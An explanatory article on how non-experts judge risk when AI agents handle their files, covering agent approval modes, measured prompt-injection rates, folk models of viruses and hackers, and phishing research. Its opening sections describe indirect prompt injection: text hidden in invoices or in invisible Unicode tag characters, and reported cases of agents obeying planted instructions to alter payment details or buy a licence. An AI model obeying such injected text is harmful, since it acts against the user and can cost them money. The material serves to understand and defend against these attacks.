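# How Non-Experts Judge Risk When AI Agents Handle Their Files

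## What changes when an AI agent opens a file instead of a person?

People without technical training have beliefs about what is dangerous on a computer, such as an attachment from a stranger, a link with an odd address, or a program nobody asked for. They formed those beliefs while opening files and clicking links themselves. AI agents now do part of that work for them. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned to write text from large amounts of existing text) that can also take actions, such as reading files, sending mail or browsing, to finish a task someone gave it. A person can give an agent a folder and a goal, leave, and come back to finished work without opening any files.

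Consumers got such agents quickly. According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic released the first version of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that requires no programming, on 12 January 2026, only for Mac owners on one subscription plan. The company made it generally available on desktop computers in April, began bringing it to the web and phones in July, and on 16 September started adding its functions to every conversation with its assistant, Claude. A subscriber who opens the app to ask a question may now be writing to a system that can also edit files, without having chosen an agent.

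### How an agent reads a file

An agent acts through tools, which are single operations it can call, such as reading an inbox or deleting a file. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* sorts tools into read tools, which bring content in, and write tools, which change something by creating a calendar entry, deleting a file or running a command. An add-on (a connector, plugin or skill) gives the agent new tools or standing instructions. For instance, a connector to a mail account can let the agent both read and send mail.

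When an agent reads an invoice, a tool typically extracts the text from the file and adds it to the model's context, the single running sequence of text that the model uses to produce its next step. The context already contains the user's request, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier steps. The model then writes either an answer or a call to another tool. The result of that call also goes into the context, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

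An AI agent can mistake text in a file for an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to applications that combine a developer's instructions and other people's material in one natural-language context, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. Models learn to follow instructions in ordinary language, and a sentence in an invoice can have exactly the same form as a request from the user. A human reader knows that the supplier wrote the invoice and the employer set the task, but a model has to work that out from the text. Training makes models better at this, but they can still get it wrong.

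Prompt injection is text in a file, message or page that an agent should treat as content but follows as an instruction. Researchers call it "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the conversation. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, with the model deceived instead of a person. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that it requires ongoing work from engineers rather than a one-time fix.

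A person and an agent can also get different texts from the same file. The person sees what the screen displays, while the agent may get every character in the file, including white letters on a white background, type too small to read and text outside the visible area. Microsoft (2026) describes another way to hide text, which uses Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode includes a block of "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary alphabet, and most programs do not display them. Their main legitimate use today is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. The recipient of an email cannot see a sentence spelled in tag characters, but a model that receives the raw text can read it.

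Extraction may make matters worse because it removes the signs that somebody hid the text. Khodayari's team asked 13 models to summarize 100 web pages with injections, in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and in 1.1% on pages that kept their markup, the code that describes layout and styling. The figure was 0.2% on raw server responses, partly because a quarter of those runs ended in errors, often when the input was too long for the model. The experiment used web pages, but a PDF reduced to bare text presumably loses the same clues.

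### The two conditions for harm

According to Anthropic, a prompt injection can succeed only if the agent can both read content from outside the user's trust boundary (the sources the user considers safe and under their control) and take actions that could harm the user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same two requirements in older terms from software security, as a "source" (a way for an attacker to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

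| | Agent cannot take harmful actions | Agent can take harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reads only trusted sources** | Lowest risk: no attacker's text comes in, and the agent can do little damage | The attacker has no obvious way in; the agent can still damage things by mistake |
| **Agent reads outside sources** | Injected text can distort an answer; harm follows only if a person acts on it | Injected text can lead straight to a harmful action |

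Removing either condition moves the user out of the bottom right-hand cell. An agent that reads a stranger's PDF but cannot send, buy or delete anything can only pass on a falsehood. An attacker has nowhere to put the instruction if the agent has full control of a mailbox but reads no outside text. Anthropic says that attacks become "more difficult" without one of the conditions. They are still possible because a distorted summary can persuade a person to do the harmful thing themselves, as the bottom left-hand cell shows.

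The trust boundary is harder to draw than the table suggests, because the risk of injection depends on who wrote the text, and where a file is stored is a poor guide to that. Anthropic gives personal files and company communications as examples of what might lie inside the boundary, but a file on someone's own computer can contain a stranger's words, as most files in a Downloads folder do.

### A bookkeeper's Downloads folder

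A bookkeeper at a small firm might ask an agent to sort the supplier invoices filling their Downloads folder by supplier and month, and to email the firm's owner a summary of the amounts due. This is an ordinary request; Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists sorting a Downloads folder and turning a folder of receipts into an expense report among its sample tasks.

One of the PDFs comes from outside the firm and contains hidden text. The bookkeeper sees an invoice with a logo, a table and a total. The extracted text also includes an instruction for any AI system that processes the document to do something the bookkeeper did not ask for, such as sending a copy of the summary to another address or reporting new bank details for a supplier.

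This short task meets both conditions. The agent has to read invoices, which are outside text, and be able to send mail. It may ignore the passage, notice it and warn the bookkeeper, or obey it. Because the bookkeeper opens nothing, they don't make the checks they would normally make before opening an attachment.

The example is invented, but it resembles a reported case. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an invoice email, reported by the security company Barracuda, that contained hidden text. The text instructed the AI system summarising the email to add a false priority item that changed a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. This attack works even on an agent that can only read and summarise, because the employee makes the transfer.

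### What the agent can reach, and when it asks

Claude Cowork, a consumer product, can read and write files in folders the user has connected. Beyond those folders, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, it first tries connectors to services such as Gmail, Google Drive or Slack, then a web browser, and finally the screen itself, where it clicks and types in the user's own programs. For screen control, which is still in beta, the agent takes screenshots, so it can see anything visible on the screen. It asks permission before using each program, and Anthropic blocks some financial programs by default. Screen control is not limited to the connected folders, because a program the user has approved can open files anywhere.

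The agent does its work on Anthropic's servers, separate from the user's machine. This protects the computer from code the agent writes, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't limit what the agent can read or send through the access it already has. For the bookkeeper, the connected folder and the mail account therefore matter more than where the work runs.

Three approval modes govern when the agent stops to ask:

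- **Manual** ("Manually approve"): the agent shows a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny one action, and waits.
- **Auto** ("Automatically approve"): the agent carries on while an automated check reviews its actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user.
- **Skip** ("Skip all approvals"): in general the agent does not ask, and nothing checks its actions.

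According to Anthropic, whether the user sees a prompt depends on both the mode and the permission the user has chosen in advance for each connector tool. If the bookkeeper has set the mail connector's sending tool to "Always allow", the message goes out without a prompt even in Manual mode. In Auto mode, the same choice also removes the automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. "Always ask" requires a prompt in all three modes, including Skip. Permanent deletion of files has a separate prompt, which does not cover screen control.

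In the merged version of the product, the menu offers only Auto and Manual. Auto is becoming the default for individual subscribers and small teams, while Manual remains the default for most enterprise use. If the sending tool is left on "Needs approval", the bookkeeper in Manual mode would see a request to send the email and could notice a strange address. In Auto mode, the check would have to catch it. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that, in the browser, this check compares a consequential action with the user's original request and blocks the action if they don't match. It should therefore block an email to a recipient the user didn't request, though Anthropic concedes that the check can miss risky actions.

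### How often injections occur in real pages and mail

The best measurement concerns the public web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about them. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. This is a lower bound, because the search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages and text inside images. Such counts also cover only attempts and don't show whether any agent obeyed the text.

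Few of these attempts resemble the bookkeeper's PDF. In a larger set of 15,387 injections, which added results from two other search services, the most common aim was to make an AI system produce garbage. Thousands more were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract data. Most of the injections came from the sites' own operators, many of whom wanted to keep AI crawlers away. Like the one in the bookkeeper's PDF, about 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor.

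The injections also rarely worked. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 test runs, or about 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and commercial closed models in 0.6%. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it. The models were writing summaries without access to tools, so these figures do not measure how likely a complete agent would be to send the email.

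A carefully written attack can succeed far more often than the stock phrases used in most attacks on the web. OpenAI describes a 2025 email, disguised as routine correspondence about staffing, that succeeded in half of the tests with one particular user request. Newer models with several layers of protection resist attacks better. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* gives second-hand figures from Anthropic's tests, which used attacks supplied by professional testers. Against Claude Opus 5, 3.8% of the attacks succeeded before the additional safeguards and none succeeded with them. Against another model, Claude Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded with safeguards.

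Attackers seem to be taking more interest. Google scanned several editions of the same web archive and found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to deter AI systems, with little sophistication, but its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. By July, some campaigns were seeking money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found a fake software manual with instructions for agents to buy a worthless $3 licence. Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and four of them made the payment.

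Prompt injections are much harder to count in email. Microsoft searched mail for invisible tag characters to find hidden instructions to AI systems. At first the remaining hits were mostly harmless leftovers from security software and researchers' tests. On 9 February 2026 the daily count jumped from about 21,000 messages to more than 1.3 million, because senders of ordinary phishing about business loans had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" to get past spam filters. The messages that Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to an AI system. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread the campaign it reported was. Injections in mail are real, but neither company's evidence shows how common they are, and a web crawl cannot show how common they are in the invoices in a private folder.

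### Beliefs and behaviour

Whether the bookkeeper foresees any of this depends on their mental model of the agent, the working idea of how it behaves that they use to predict what it will do. Someone who pictures the agent as a careful clerk will expect it to put a suspicious invoice aside, while someone who pictures it as a search function will not expect it to act on an invoice at all. Either picture can guide their decision about which folder to connect, even if it is inaccurate.

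Researchers study mental models by interviewing people, surveying them or having them explain what they think is happening. Behaviour has to be observed in experiments or product logs, and it may not match the mental models people describe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. They might have read the prompts and found nearly all of them harmless, trusted the agent, or stopped looking, and the approval rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations. An interview might, but people who say they check every request may not do so when they are busy.

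A wrong belief can also lead to safe behaviour. A bookkeeper who refuses to connect the mail account because "the AI might catch a virus" has misunderstood the danger, but has still left the agent with no way to send anything.

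## What do non-experts believe about viruses and hackers?

Much of the research on what non-experts believe about computer threats builds on one interview study. For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed 33 home computer users in the United States who had no training in computer security. In these semi-structured interviews, he prepared questions but could follow up on whatever a person brought up, and he refined the interviews over several rounds. He chose people who differed widely to collect as many different beliefs as possible, so the sample can show that a belief exists but not how many people hold it.

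Wash sorted what he heard into folk models, which are mental models that many non-experts share. He found four about viruses (a word people often use for any malicious software) and four about hackers.

### The eight folk models

*A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Kauer, Günther and colleagues, 2012) repeated the study in Germany and found the same eight models. Its participants' answers give a good idea of what each model contains.

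People with the simplest model of viruses think of them only as bad. They expect some annoying or harmful effect but know little about what a virus does, and they think viruses come from dubious websites, infected USB sticks or email attachments. Others see viruses as buggy software that crashes the computer, slows it down or corrupts files, without any particular purpose. Both groups believe that people catch a virus only by downloading or running something. People who think that viruses cause mischief expect pop-up advertisements or lost data, often have an idea of who writes viruses, and believe that visiting a bad website can be enough to catch one. People with the last model believe that viruses support crime by recording passwords, stealing identities or taking money from bank accounts.

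The four hacker models differ in who the hackers are and how they choose victims. In the first, hackers are young, very skilled people who break into computers for fun or to impress others, much like graffiti artists. In the second, they are like burglars, who break in to steal things such as credit card details and could pick anyone. In the third, they are professional criminals who work in organised groups and choose victims by their value, such as companies and rich people. In the fourth, they are contractors who collect personal data in bulk, usually from large companies, and sell it to criminals.

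Every German participant held more than one of these eight models, so the models do not sort people into types. Some participants also had trouble telling the different kinds of hacker apart.

### Why people reject good advice

Wash found that people use these models to choose security software, to decide which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest. Their reasoning can be sensible given what they believe. Someone who thinks hackers pursue only companies and millionaires, and who is neither, has little reason to spend time and money on protection. The German participants who held this model didn't think they were worthwhile targets, so they didn't try to protect themselves. They may have nothing against firewalls, but telling them again to install one would not help much, because they disagree with experts about whom hackers attack.

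The German interviews show how each model affected people's precautions:

| Folk model | Belief that affects precautions | What German participants with this model did |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses are bad | A virus gets in only if the user downloads or runs it | Used antivirus software, mostly for reassurance; felt safe if they avoided suspicious links |
| Viruses are buggy software | A virus is annoying but has no purpose | Used antivirus software and took care over which files to trust; one kept downloading "cracks" for games despite expecting viruses in them |
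| Viruses cause mischief | Visiting a bad website can be enough, and antivirus software misses some viruses | Used security software without relying on it completely |
| Viruses support crime | A virus can steal money or an identity | Worried about theft, but still found online banking worthwhile |
| Hackers are graffiti artists | Hackers choose victims by chance or attack people they know | Mostly did not know how to protect themselves |
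| Hackers are burglars | Anyone can be a victim, but "my computer" has nothing worth stealing | About half did not know what to do after an attack; during one, they would disconnect or shut down |
| Hackers are professional criminals | Hackers choose rich or important victims | Did not try to protect themselves |
| Hackers are contractors | Hackers attack companies that store many people's data | Mostly limited the data they gave to online services and used a different password for each site |

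The last two rows show how much a small difference in belief can matter. Both groups thought hackers were mainly interested in someone else, but people with the contractor model also knew that a company under attack might be storing their data. This gave them a reason to use separate passwords.

Wash used botnets to show how gaps in these models can cause harm. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker uses against third parties, for example to send spam. The attacker wants the computer itself, so it doesn't matter whether its owner is rich or keeps anything valuable on it. The computer may keep working normally. According to Michigan Public's *Myths about online threats impact computer security* (2011), Wash said that many people picture hackers as mischievous teenagers looking for attention. Someone who believes this might expect a break-in to leave an obvious sign and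 conclude that a computer without one is safe. But some Germans who saw hackers as young hobbyists thought that a hacker could steal their files without their noticing.

A folk model can also lead people, even experts, to dismiss evidence. *Mining the Mind* (Thompson and McGill, 2017) describes a gas explosion that killed 11 miners at the Moura mine in Queensland in 1994. There had been signs for six weeks that the coal was heating up, but the people responsible discounted them because they believed that coal took six months to reach a dangerous temperature. Similarly, a computer user who believes that viruses cause crashes could dismiss a warning because the computer is running smoothly.

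### Do the models hold in another country?

Kauer's team followed Wash's method as closely as they could. They first interviewed 17 people about their security habits and the threats they knew of. About four weeks later, they interviewed nine people about three scenarios: a friend finds malicious software on the participant's computer, a hacker attacks the participant, and the police report that someone has stolen the participant's identity. Each interview took about 90 minutes.

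The team found three further models, all of which fit events of the time. Some participants believed that governments write viruses, and some that governments employ hackers. They mentioned the *Staatstrojaner*, German police surveillance software that had been in the news. Others described hackers with a cause, such as the group Anonymous. Kauer and colleagues suggest that news coverage created these models, though they also consider cultural differences. If news coverage did create them, a list of folk models from 2010 will gradually go out of date.

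The German researchers found the same eight models in a second country, which is encouraging, but they knew Wash's list before they sorted their own interviews, and this may have made matches easier to see. All the German interviewees who thought of viruses as generally bad used antivirus software, even those who had never had a virus, but not all the Americans with this model did. The same belief can therefore go with different precautions, perhaps because habits, prices or preinstalled software differ.

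### How common are these beliefs?

Thompson and McGill turned Wash's models into a questionnaire and gave it to 609 adults in the United States. For each question, such as why hackers break into computers, participants ranked several answers. Most ranked theft of information first as the purpose of viruses (67%) and of hacking (82%). Asked whom hackers target, 54% ranked "anyone" first, and 35% chose a matter of opportunity that could include themselves. Someone who believes that hackers ignore ordinary people can sensibly reject security advice, but only about 11% of this sample put that belief first. They chose one of two answers beginning with "not me": that hackers want rich and important people, or that they want large databases.

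The survey also raises doubts about whether the eight models are separate. When Thompson and McGill used an algorithm to group people with similar answers, they settled on two groups for viruses and two for hackers. About three quarters of participants associated viruses with crime and the rest with mischief or disruption. For hackers, participants split almost evenly between those who imagined independent hackers and those who imagined organised crime. The number of groups depends partly on the researchers' judgement, and participants could choose only among beliefs that Wash had already described, or "other". Still, the eight models are probably better understood as ideas that people combine than as eight kinds of user.

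These beliefs were weakly linked to behaviour. Thompson and McGill asked 299 of the participants which of five precautions they took on their phones and tablets. Those who associated hackers with organised crime reported an average of 2.41 precautions, against 2.01 for those who imagined independent hackers. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but it was one of six comparisons, so chance is a plausible explanation. The two virus groups did not differ significantly in their precautions.

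Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, had earlier surveyed 1,993 internet users in the United States, recruited from a commercial survey panel to be representative. They measured how strongly people held five beliefs:

- viruses create visible problems
- it is possible to protect against viruses
- people catch viruses on the internet
- hackers target home computer users
- hackers target others

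Many participants held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to report taking precautions. Wash and Rader concluded that different people need different messages, and that security education must do more than give everyone more information.

The 2015 survey suggests that many people have no firm beliefs about viruses and hackers to act on. Wash's interviews could instead give the impression that the main problem is firm but mistaken beliefs. However, the survey cannot show that weak beliefs cause inaction. People who install security software may form stronger opinions about viruses afterwards, and people who are unsure how to answer one part of a questionnaire may be unsure about the rest. The survey also relies on people's own reports of the precautions they take.

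Education also made a difference. *Digital Security — A Question of Perspective* (Herbert, Becker and colleagues, 2022) summarises the 2015 results, noting that people with less education were more likely to be resigned about viruses and hackers. People with more education reported taking more precautions but rarely considered themselves vulnerable.

A much larger survey found similar uncertainty in other countries. For *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?*, Herbert, Becker and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,351 people in 12 countries, including China, India, Mexico and South Africa. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on eight topics, including the false statement that a computer has no malware if its owner notices nothing suspicious. The researchers found few outright misconceptions, though the belief that changing passwords regularly is important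 for security was a widespread exception. Many people neither clearly agreed nor disagreed with the statements, which the researchers interpret as general uncertainty. A person's country was the strongest predictor of misconceptions, so models from the United States and Germany may not transfer well elsewhere.

### What has changed since 2010?

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Wash's 2010 interview study at the field's main conferences in recent years. For *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) searched 13 conferences and workshops for studies published between 2016 and 2025 that repeated earlier research with human participants. They found only 24, none of which repeated Wash's study. Their search could have missed papers published elsewhere or not labelled as replications.

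The closest recent work is about where security beliefs come from. In 2022, Pfeffer and colleagues repeated a study Wash co-wrote on the stories people hear about security threats, using a diverse sample instead of only students. In *Replication*, Baig, Kazan and colleagues extended earlier research on films and television by studying how they shape the security beliefs of 23 people with technical backgrounds. Neither study shows whether the eight models are still common among non-experts.

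Wash's folk models mostly concern attackers the victim does not know. *Should I Worry?* (2018), a study of how people in different countries respond to problems with their accounts, identified four more models for attackers the victim knows. All of Wash's models involve either a malicious program or a person who breaks in. A prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in an invoice, is neither, so it does not obviously fit any of them.

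### Can a wrong model keep people safe?

Security education often tries to make non-experts think more like experts. Wash and Rader (2011) argue in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that this is unnecessary, because a mental model can lead to good decisions without being technically correct. They propose that researchers instead learn how to shape people's models to promote safe behaviour.

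The German interviews offer some support. Some participants believed that they could catch a virus only by clicking on or downloading something. They were wrong, because some websites can infect a visitor's computer without either, but the belief gave them a good reason to avoid strange links and attachments. Participants who correctly thought that anyone could be a hacker's victim often had no idea what to do about it. A wrong belief can therefore keep people safer than a correct one if it leads them to take a useful precaution.

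A wrong mental model protects people only while threats behave as the model predicts. Someone who relies on not clicking has no defence against a website that can infect their computer without a click, and may feel safer than they are. Thompson and McgGill point out that mental models resist change, and would rather have developers learn what users believe and design software so that decisions based on those beliefs are safe. Kauer's team is more hopeful about changing the beliefs, because news coverage seems to have done so in Germany. Either way, people who rely on a rule about clicking will need to revise it once an agent opens their files.

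## How do people decide whether a file, link or program is safe?

People usually judge whether a file, link or program is safe by visible cues, such as the sender's name, a logo or the address behind a link. They rarely examine what is inside a file or program before they open it. A cue is reliable only if it differs between safe and dangerous things and attackers cannot easily copy it. Most research on cues concerns phishing, in which attackers use a message or website to impersonate somebody else and get people to do something they otherwise would not. Researchers have studied files and programs less.

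### Files and found USB drives

To test whether people open files from an unknown source, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois campus in April 2015 (*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, 2016). Some drives had no label. Others had keys attached, a return address, or the words "confidential" or "final exam solutions". The files had names that suited the drive, such as a résumé or holiday photos, but each was a web page. Opening one loaded an image from the researchers' server, which let them count the drives on which someone had opened a file. The page also explained the study and offered the finder a paid survey.

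People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%), the first within six minutes. Because someone can plug in a drive without opening anything on it, the researchers put the attack's success rate between 45% and 98%. The lower figure is more reliable, because the upper one counts every missing drive as a success, even though finders returned 36 drives that they had apparently never connected. The setting may matter too. In a similar earlier test commissioned by the trade association CompTIA, people opened only 17% of 200 drives left in public places in four cities.

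People who find a drive don't know who left it and weren't expecting it. They could still judge it by its appearance, but that made little difference to whether they opened its files. They opened files on 45% of the unlabelled drives, 50% of the drives with each tempting label and 53% of those with keys. The rate was lower for drives with a return address, at 29%, perhaps because finders could contact the owner without plugging the drive in. With only about 60 drives of each kind, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

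Most of the 62 finders who completed the survey were students. When asked why they had connected the drive, 68% said they wanted to return it and 18% said they were curious. People may overstate their good intentions, and the files they opened first suggest mixed motives. Among 33 participants who found drives with personal files, 14 started with the résumé, which might have contained contact details, and 13 started with a holiday photo.

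In the survey, 68% of finders said they had taken no precautions. Ten people had scanned the files with antivirus software, and five relied on their computer's built-in security, including one who wrote, "I trust my macbook to be a good defense against viruses". Another five used a computer they were willing to put at risk, either their own or the university's. They seem to have recognised the danger but opened the files anyway.

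Some finders also looked at the file's extension, the ending of its name, which normally determines what program opens it. On Windows, an ".exe" file is itself a program, while a malicious PDF usually has to exploit a flaw in the software that displays it. The files on the drives had double extensions, such as "resume.pdf.html", which can look like a PDF because Windows hides familiar extensions by default. One finder noticed that a supposed picture had a web page's extension and opened it to find out why. Several others thought the ".html" extension made the files safer, although a web page can lead straight to a malicious site.

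These comments show that people can notice the relevant detail and still misinterpret it. They do not establish how many people know which file types can be harmful, and the experiment did not separate the effect of a file's icon from the effect of its name.

### Senders, expectations and mistakes in email

*Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection* (Wash, Nthala and Rader, 2021) reports a February 2020 survey of 297 people in the United States who had no technical expertise. Each participant recalled one suspicious email and answered questions about it. A request to do something stood out most often (76%), followed by the topic (52%), links (44%), mistakes or poor quality (41%) and the sender's name (38%).

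Fewer than 20% said that an attachment had stood out. Only 19% of the emails asked the recipient to open one, and many of the others probably had no attachment, so the low figure may not mean that people overlook attachments.

Nearly all of the emails (95%) were unexpected. Wash and his co-authors consider unexpectedness an especially useful clue because only the recipient knows what they were expecting, and a spam filter can hardly measure it. One participant recognised a fake bill immediately because they knew that the supposed sender paid their firm and never the other way round, which they could not have learned from technical knowledge.

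However, the survey cannot show how well expectation separates real mail from fake. Participants chose emails they had already found suspicious, so the fakes that matched their expectations are missing. The survey also did not compare these emails with genuine ones, many of which are unexpected too. A bookkeeper who receives invoices all month, some from unfamiliar suppliers, may not find a false invoice unexpected or strange.

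People's expectations can even help an attacker. Wash and colleagues describe a role-play study in which Julie Downs and others identified three ways non-experts made sense of suspicious emails. People reasoned that the message seemed to be meant for them, that it was normal to hear from companies they dealt with, or that reputable companies send email. None of these strategies helped them recognise a well-made fake.

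A familiar sender is a strong cue that a message is safe, but attackers can forge it. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) cites an experiment in which Jagatic and colleagues used information on the internet to map friendships among university students. They then sent phishing emails that appeared to come from a friend, and 72% of recipients responded, compared with 16% for a similar email from an unknown address. In interviews for the paper's own study, all 22 participants said they regularly clicked links from friends, colleagues and university organisations.

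Spelling can mislead people about whether an email is genuine. In the 2020 survey, 32% of participants said that unexpected typos or similar problems had made the email's text feel wrong. But one participant called the company about a badly written fraud alert, using a number they already knew, and learned that the alert was genuine. Language models now make it easy to write a phishing email without mistakes, so good spelling is even weaker evidence that an email is genuine than it was in 2020.

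In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails with 26 different cues to more than 50,000 Walmart employees. The cues belonged to five types, including errors such as bad grammar, technical signs such as a suspicious sender address or attachment type, and visual signs such as an outdated logo (Jacobs and Sharp, 2023). In the test, 7.22% of employees clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 people suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking.

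The email as a whole seems to affect whether people click. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company with phishing emails. The researchers rated each email's difficulty on the Phish Scale, from the US standards agency NIST, which combines the number of visible flaws with how well the story fits the recipient's situation. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. Because the scale combines both factors, these results cannot separate the effect of a more believable story from that of fewer visible flaws.

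### Where a link leads

People are often told to check a link's address before clicking, but this works only if they can read addresses. In *What is this URL's Destination?*, Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020) tested that skill on 1,929 people from two online work platforms. Participants saw 23 web addresses, chose from a list where each one would lead, and rated how safe it would be to click.

The most important rule is to read a site's name from right to left. In "profile.facebook.com", the last two parts, "facebook.com", are the domain, and the domain's owner controls the site. The part before the domain is a subdomain, which the owner can name freely. The owner of "profile.com" could therefore create "facebook.profile.com" without any connection to Facebook.

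Twelve of the addresses tested this rule. Participants gave the right answer for an average of 5.2 out of 6 addresses when a company's name was in the domain, but only 1.2 out of 6 when it was in the subdomain. The higher score doesn't show much skill, because people who just look for a name they recognise would also get those addresses right. About 32% of participants chose the named company all 12 times, and only 8.3% answered all 12 correctly.

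Experience helped a little. A group of heavy technology users, 38% of whom had some experience with coding or web development, was right about 25% of the addresses with a company name in the subdomain, compared with 16% for the group with the least coding experience. Participants also had trouble with more complicated addresses. "facebook.com@google.com" leads to Google, because browsers treat the text before the @ as a user name, but only 15% of participants chose Google and 28% chose Facebook.

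Participants may have done better than the general public would, since users of these platforms tend to have above-average technical skills. But the invitation and instructions did not mention security, so participants had no special reason to look for tricks. The study measured whether they could read an address, and someone who misreads one in a survey might still avoid the link in a strange email.

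Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, found that people were confident they could identify a website from its address, but several ways of disguising the address could fool them. According to *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), users still struggle to pay attention to the address, understand its parts and decide whether it leads where they expect. Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021) note in *I Don't Need an Expert!* that even security experts have trouble without tools, because the text of an address often isn't enough. They may need to look up other information, such as the domain's age.

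People who can read web addresses seem to be safer from phishing. For *Behavioral Response to Phishing Risk* (2007), Downs, Holbrook and Cranor surveyed 232 computer users and had them respond to emails in a role-play exercise. Those who interpreted web addresses correctly were less likely to fall for phishing, while beliefs about how serious the consequences would be did not predict behaviour. This is only a correlation, and people who understand web addresses probably know other useful things about the web.

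### How a website looks

A person who has followed a link can also judge the page itself. In the main experiment in *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 university students and staff a series of websites and asked whether each was genuine. All but three came from non-technical fields. The participants knew some sites would be fake, so they were probably more careful than usual.

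Nineteen of the sites counted towards the score, and 12 of these were fake. Participants judged an average of 11.6 sites correctly, slightly fewer than the 12 they would have got right by calling every site fake.

Five participants looked only at the page's content, such as its logos, layout and language. They had the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9. One of them said of the address bar, "I never look at the letters and numbers up there". The other 17 also considered the address, and some checked other security signs in the browser.

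The most successful fake copied the Bank of the West home page and used the address "bankofthevvest.com", with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Many found the design and the amount of detail convincing, and two mentioned an animated bear, which one said "would take a lot of effort to copy". Copying a page takes little effort, and links on the fake can lead to the real site. One participant opened the Chinese version of the page, which was on the real bank's site, and concluded that no fake could be so good.

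Technical knowledge didn't always help. One of the people fooled was a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, who thought part of the address matched what he remembered. The only participant to spot the double v in the address had no security knowledge. Those who thought the site was genuine rated their certainty at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 for the two who recognised the fake.

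The same reasoning made people reject genuine sites. For example, 77% of participants thought a real page from the stockbroker E*Trade was fake. The page had a plain design for mobile phones, and its address belonged to another company. A simple but genuine login page can therefore look less trustworthy than a fake that copies every detail of a real one.

Browsers have changed a great deal since 2006, and 22 people are too few to estimate how often such fakes succeed today. The study is still useful because it records how participants explained their decisions. They treated effort and polish as signs of honesty, even though anyone can copy a polished page.

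### Programs and add-ons

People who install an app or browser extension usually see different cues: a store listing, a brand name, a star rating and reviews. These mostly reflect whether other users liked the product. A reviewer can report that an extension blocks ads well without knowing that it also collects their browsing history.

None of the experiments above involved installing software, so they offer only indirect evidence about these cues. The closest parallel is how people respond to endorsements on websites. Six participants in Dhamija's study clicked a security company's logo on the fake bank page. The logo opened a genuine page confirming the real bank's identity. Any site could link to that page, and participants would have had to compare two addresses to discover the trick. In another experiment, *Deceit and Deception*, endorsement logos made sites with deceptive addresses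 seem more authentic. Addresses that matched the page's content, such as "www-wellsfargo.com", had the same effect.

A well-known brand on a store listing could reassure people in the same way, especially if they don't check who published the product. But a store may remove malicious products and verify publishers, which nobody does for a random web page. Trusting a listing may be more reasonable than trusting a logo on a web page, so phishing studies can't show how often people are wrong to trust a listing.

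### How experts recognise a fake

Experts do not seem to begin by checking every address. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had successfully spotted in their own inboxes. He identified three stages:

1. **Making sense of the email.** The expert first reads it like any other message, tries to relate it to the rest of their life, and notices small things that seem wrong.
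2. **Suspicion and investigation.** Some feature, usually a link they are supposed to click, reminds them of phishing. They then look for technical details that can settle the question.
3. **Dealing with it.** Once they are sure, they delete or report the email.

The small oddities are often personal. In an article on the website IDM, Wash gives the example of a colleague who emails about something they would normally have mentioned in person first. Such a detail proves nothing, and the experts felt only uneasy until something made them think of phishing. An expert who never thinks of phishing may explain the oddity away without checking the address.

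Non-experts follow much the same process. In the 2020 survey, 73% took at least one step to investigate the suspicious email, most often by looking more closely at the sender's address (36%). In Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), Wash describes interviews in which most people contacted the sender or asked someone for help instead of looking at technical details, and still reached the right answer. Nthala and Wash similarly found in *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails* that non-experts use their social connections to investigate.

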